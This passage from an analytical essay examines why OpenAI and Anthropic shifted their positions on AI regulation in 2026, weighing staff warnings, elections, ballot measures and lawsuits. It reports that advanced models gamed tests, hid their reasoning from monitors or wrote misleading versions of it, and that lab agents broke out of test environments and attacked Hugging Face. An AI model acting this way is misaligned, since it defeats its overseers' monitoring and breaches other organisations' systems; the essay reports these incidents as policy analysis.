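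The warnings became more frequent in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February with an open letter saying the world was in peril. In September Amodei publicly agreed with a whistleblower from his own company, as Lansing noted. The same month Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X that AI development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Training by reward teaches a model to pass tests, sometimes by cheating. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning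 from the people monitoring them or written a misleading version of it.

Some staff thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the company. Anthropic replied that keeping models inside would not make them safe, and said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

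Mills's two dozen sources can't show what most of the labs' staff think. Anthropic alone employed just over 3,000 people in May, according to Transformer, and some of the sources worked at neither company. But the employees among them were speaking against their own financial interest as shareholders. Several also feared that executives would choose profit over safety or had lost touch with the danger, so we should not treat a lab's official position as the view of its staff.

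Staff can influence a lab because rivals compete hard for researchers, and a lab may lose those who think its policies are reckless. This gives managers a commercial reason to support regulation even if they do not share their employees' fears. That reason may be stronger at Anthropic, which has recruited many people who worry about catastrophic risk.

### Similar incentives, different positions

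OpenAI and Anthropic make similar products, compete for the same customers and need enormous sums for computing power. If commercial incentives determined a lab's position, the two companies should have agreed more often. They disagreed about SB 1047, the Illinois liability bill, the Massachusetts evaluations and, in September 2026, the Senate's AI safety talks. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the labs, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups doubted the plan because they feared the result would let the industry police itself.

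Beliefs could explain the difference, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI safely. But the two companies also have different relations with the Trump administration. Transformer reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the biggest donors to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. Anthropic is suing the Pentagon. A federal law that leaves enforcement to officials is less risky for a company those officials like. This helps explain why Anthropic distrusted the Senate talks and why its own October draft required the government to go to court before blocking a model.

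It does not explain Anthropic's support for Massachusetts, where state officials would enforce the law. The difference in customers may help explain that. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, many of which use its models to write code, while OpenAI has a much larger consumer service. A bank that gives an AI system access to its software may value outside testing more than a student who wants help with an essay does. Published evaluations would then be worth more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how much business customers value such tests.

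### Voters and data centres

Americans were uneasy about AI long before the labs changed their positions. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, then stayed at about half through 2025. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development. While public opinion changed little between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI went from opposing SB 1047 in 2024 to endorsing outside audits in 2026. If voters were behind OpenAI's change, it was because politicians had begun to act on an opinion that most people already held.

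The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. How much AI contributed is less clear. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favoured safety rules did well, but a candidate funded by either side can win for many reasons unrelated to AI.

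Voters sent their clearest message on data centres, backing efforts to restrict them. *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* (Gil, 2026) reports that two days later OpenAI promised to limit its use of nondisclosure agreements with public officials and to pay the electricity and energy infrastructure costs of future data centres that it owns and operates. It also promised to be open about construction plans and noise, and to plan its water use with each community in mind.

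This looks like a concession to voters, but OpenAI had probably prepared the promises earlier, because two days is very little time to write a national policy. It may have waited for the result before publishing them. The company could also drop the promises, and they had nothing to do with how it trains or tests models. A company that wants to keep building data centres has to win over the towns where it builds them, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk.

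### The California ballot measures

Voters had more direct influence over OpenAI in California, where citizens can put a proposed law on the ballot. In late 2025 Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety in media and technology, proposed a measure to restrict chatbots used by children. OpenAI proposed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two sides agreed to combine them.

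California's ballot-measure rules explain why OpenAI would want both a rival measure and a deal. If voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails, so a milder rival could have displaced the Common Sense measure even if both had passed. But a campaign against a children's charity would have been expensive and embarrassing. Losing would have been worse, because legislators usually cannot change a voter-approved law without asking voters again, though they can amend an ordinary law much more easily.

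The issue ended up in the legislature, which passed SB 1119 on 31 August. The bill, known as Adam's Law, is named after a teenager who died by suicide after consulting ChatGPT. It requires AI companies to determine users' ages, give parents tools to limit their children's time with chatbots, and undergo independent audits. It also restricts advertising to children. Novak (2026), in *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, reported that Altman had tried to speak to the governor the week before to influence the legislation. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, saw OpenAI's part in the negotiations as a change in its approach to state regulation.

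This is the best evidence in the labs' record for the electoral-threat explanation. OpenAI proposed its measure only after someone else had threatened to put one on the ballot, and it kept trying to shape the terms until the bill passed. However, the teenager's parents had sued OpenAI in August 2025, before either side proposed a measure. The lawsuit gave the company a separate reason to accept child-safety rules, because complying with a clear legal standard can help a defendant in court. Philip Morris hoped federal regulation would help it in a similar way.

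### What the dates can separate

The break-in at Hugging Face and the election, a little over three months apart, are the two most obvious outside causes of the labs' behaviour in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | OpenAI and Common Sense Media combine their ballot measures |
| May | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse outside audits in Illinois |
| 10 June | Anthropic asks Congress to let the government block dangerous models |
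| 22 July | The Hugging Face break-in makes headlines |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 15 September | OpenAI backs federal audits |
| Late September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 5 November | OpenAI announces its data-centre promises |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over the break-in |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his five principles |

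OpenAI endorsed audits in Illinois two months before the break-in became public, so the scandal did not start its move towards outside checks. It did not prompt Anthropic's request for a power to block models either. However, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out of their test environments for months before they attacked Hugging Face. If managers already knew about this in May, private worry could have influenced them before the scandal became public.

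OpenAI's August request to California is the decision we can most confidently link to the break-in, because its wording matches what happened. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2025, but it now wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that definition, and California's existing rules had not required OpenAI to report it. An agent that flooded a public service with junk would probably fall outside the definition unless it also stole something.

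Despite the break-in, OpenAI was still fighting the Massachusetts evaluations that month. It wanted developers to watch their own models more closely, but it did not want outsiders to test them more often.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also came before the election and the lawsuit. OpenAI thought the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A delay costs a company sales, so this is stronger evidence of concern than a letter to legislators. But a second break-in would also have been very expensive for OpenAI, and it could delay the release without accepting any rule.

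The elections could have affected the labs' positions even before 3 November. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm, so the labs could have expected a Congress more favourable to regulation. Likewise, OpenAI could expect lawsuits as soon as the break-in became public. According to the Los Angeles Times, California alleged in its suit that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, an argument a competent lawyer could have predicted in July.

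When the dates don't show why a company wants regulation, the terms it asks for can help. A company that fears the next Congress should want a mild federal law before that Congress meets, as Steve Parrish of Philip Morris did in 2001. OpenAI's request that Congress act before adjourning fits this pattern. A company reacting to an accident should ask for duties that would have covered the accident, as OpenAI did in California. OpenAI seems to have responded to both pressures.

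A rough comparison with other labs suggests that OpenAI's breakout mattered more than the election in its request for changes to SB 53. OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes. Google faced the same election, but Constantin reports breakouts that summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and mentions none at Google. Meta had also disclosed a breakout but had not made the same request, so a breakout alone does not lead a lab to ask for stricter rules.

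Amodei's principles of 30 November are the hardest to explain by timing. They followed the election, California's lawsuit, the criticism of Anthropic's leaked draft and the Axios report on its worried staff, all within seven weeks. The idea of limiting the pace of development is older. Amodei had published an essay on it by September, and Anthropic described such limits in its October prospectus. But the licensed testers were missing from the October draft, and either the criticism of that draft or the election result could have led him to add them.
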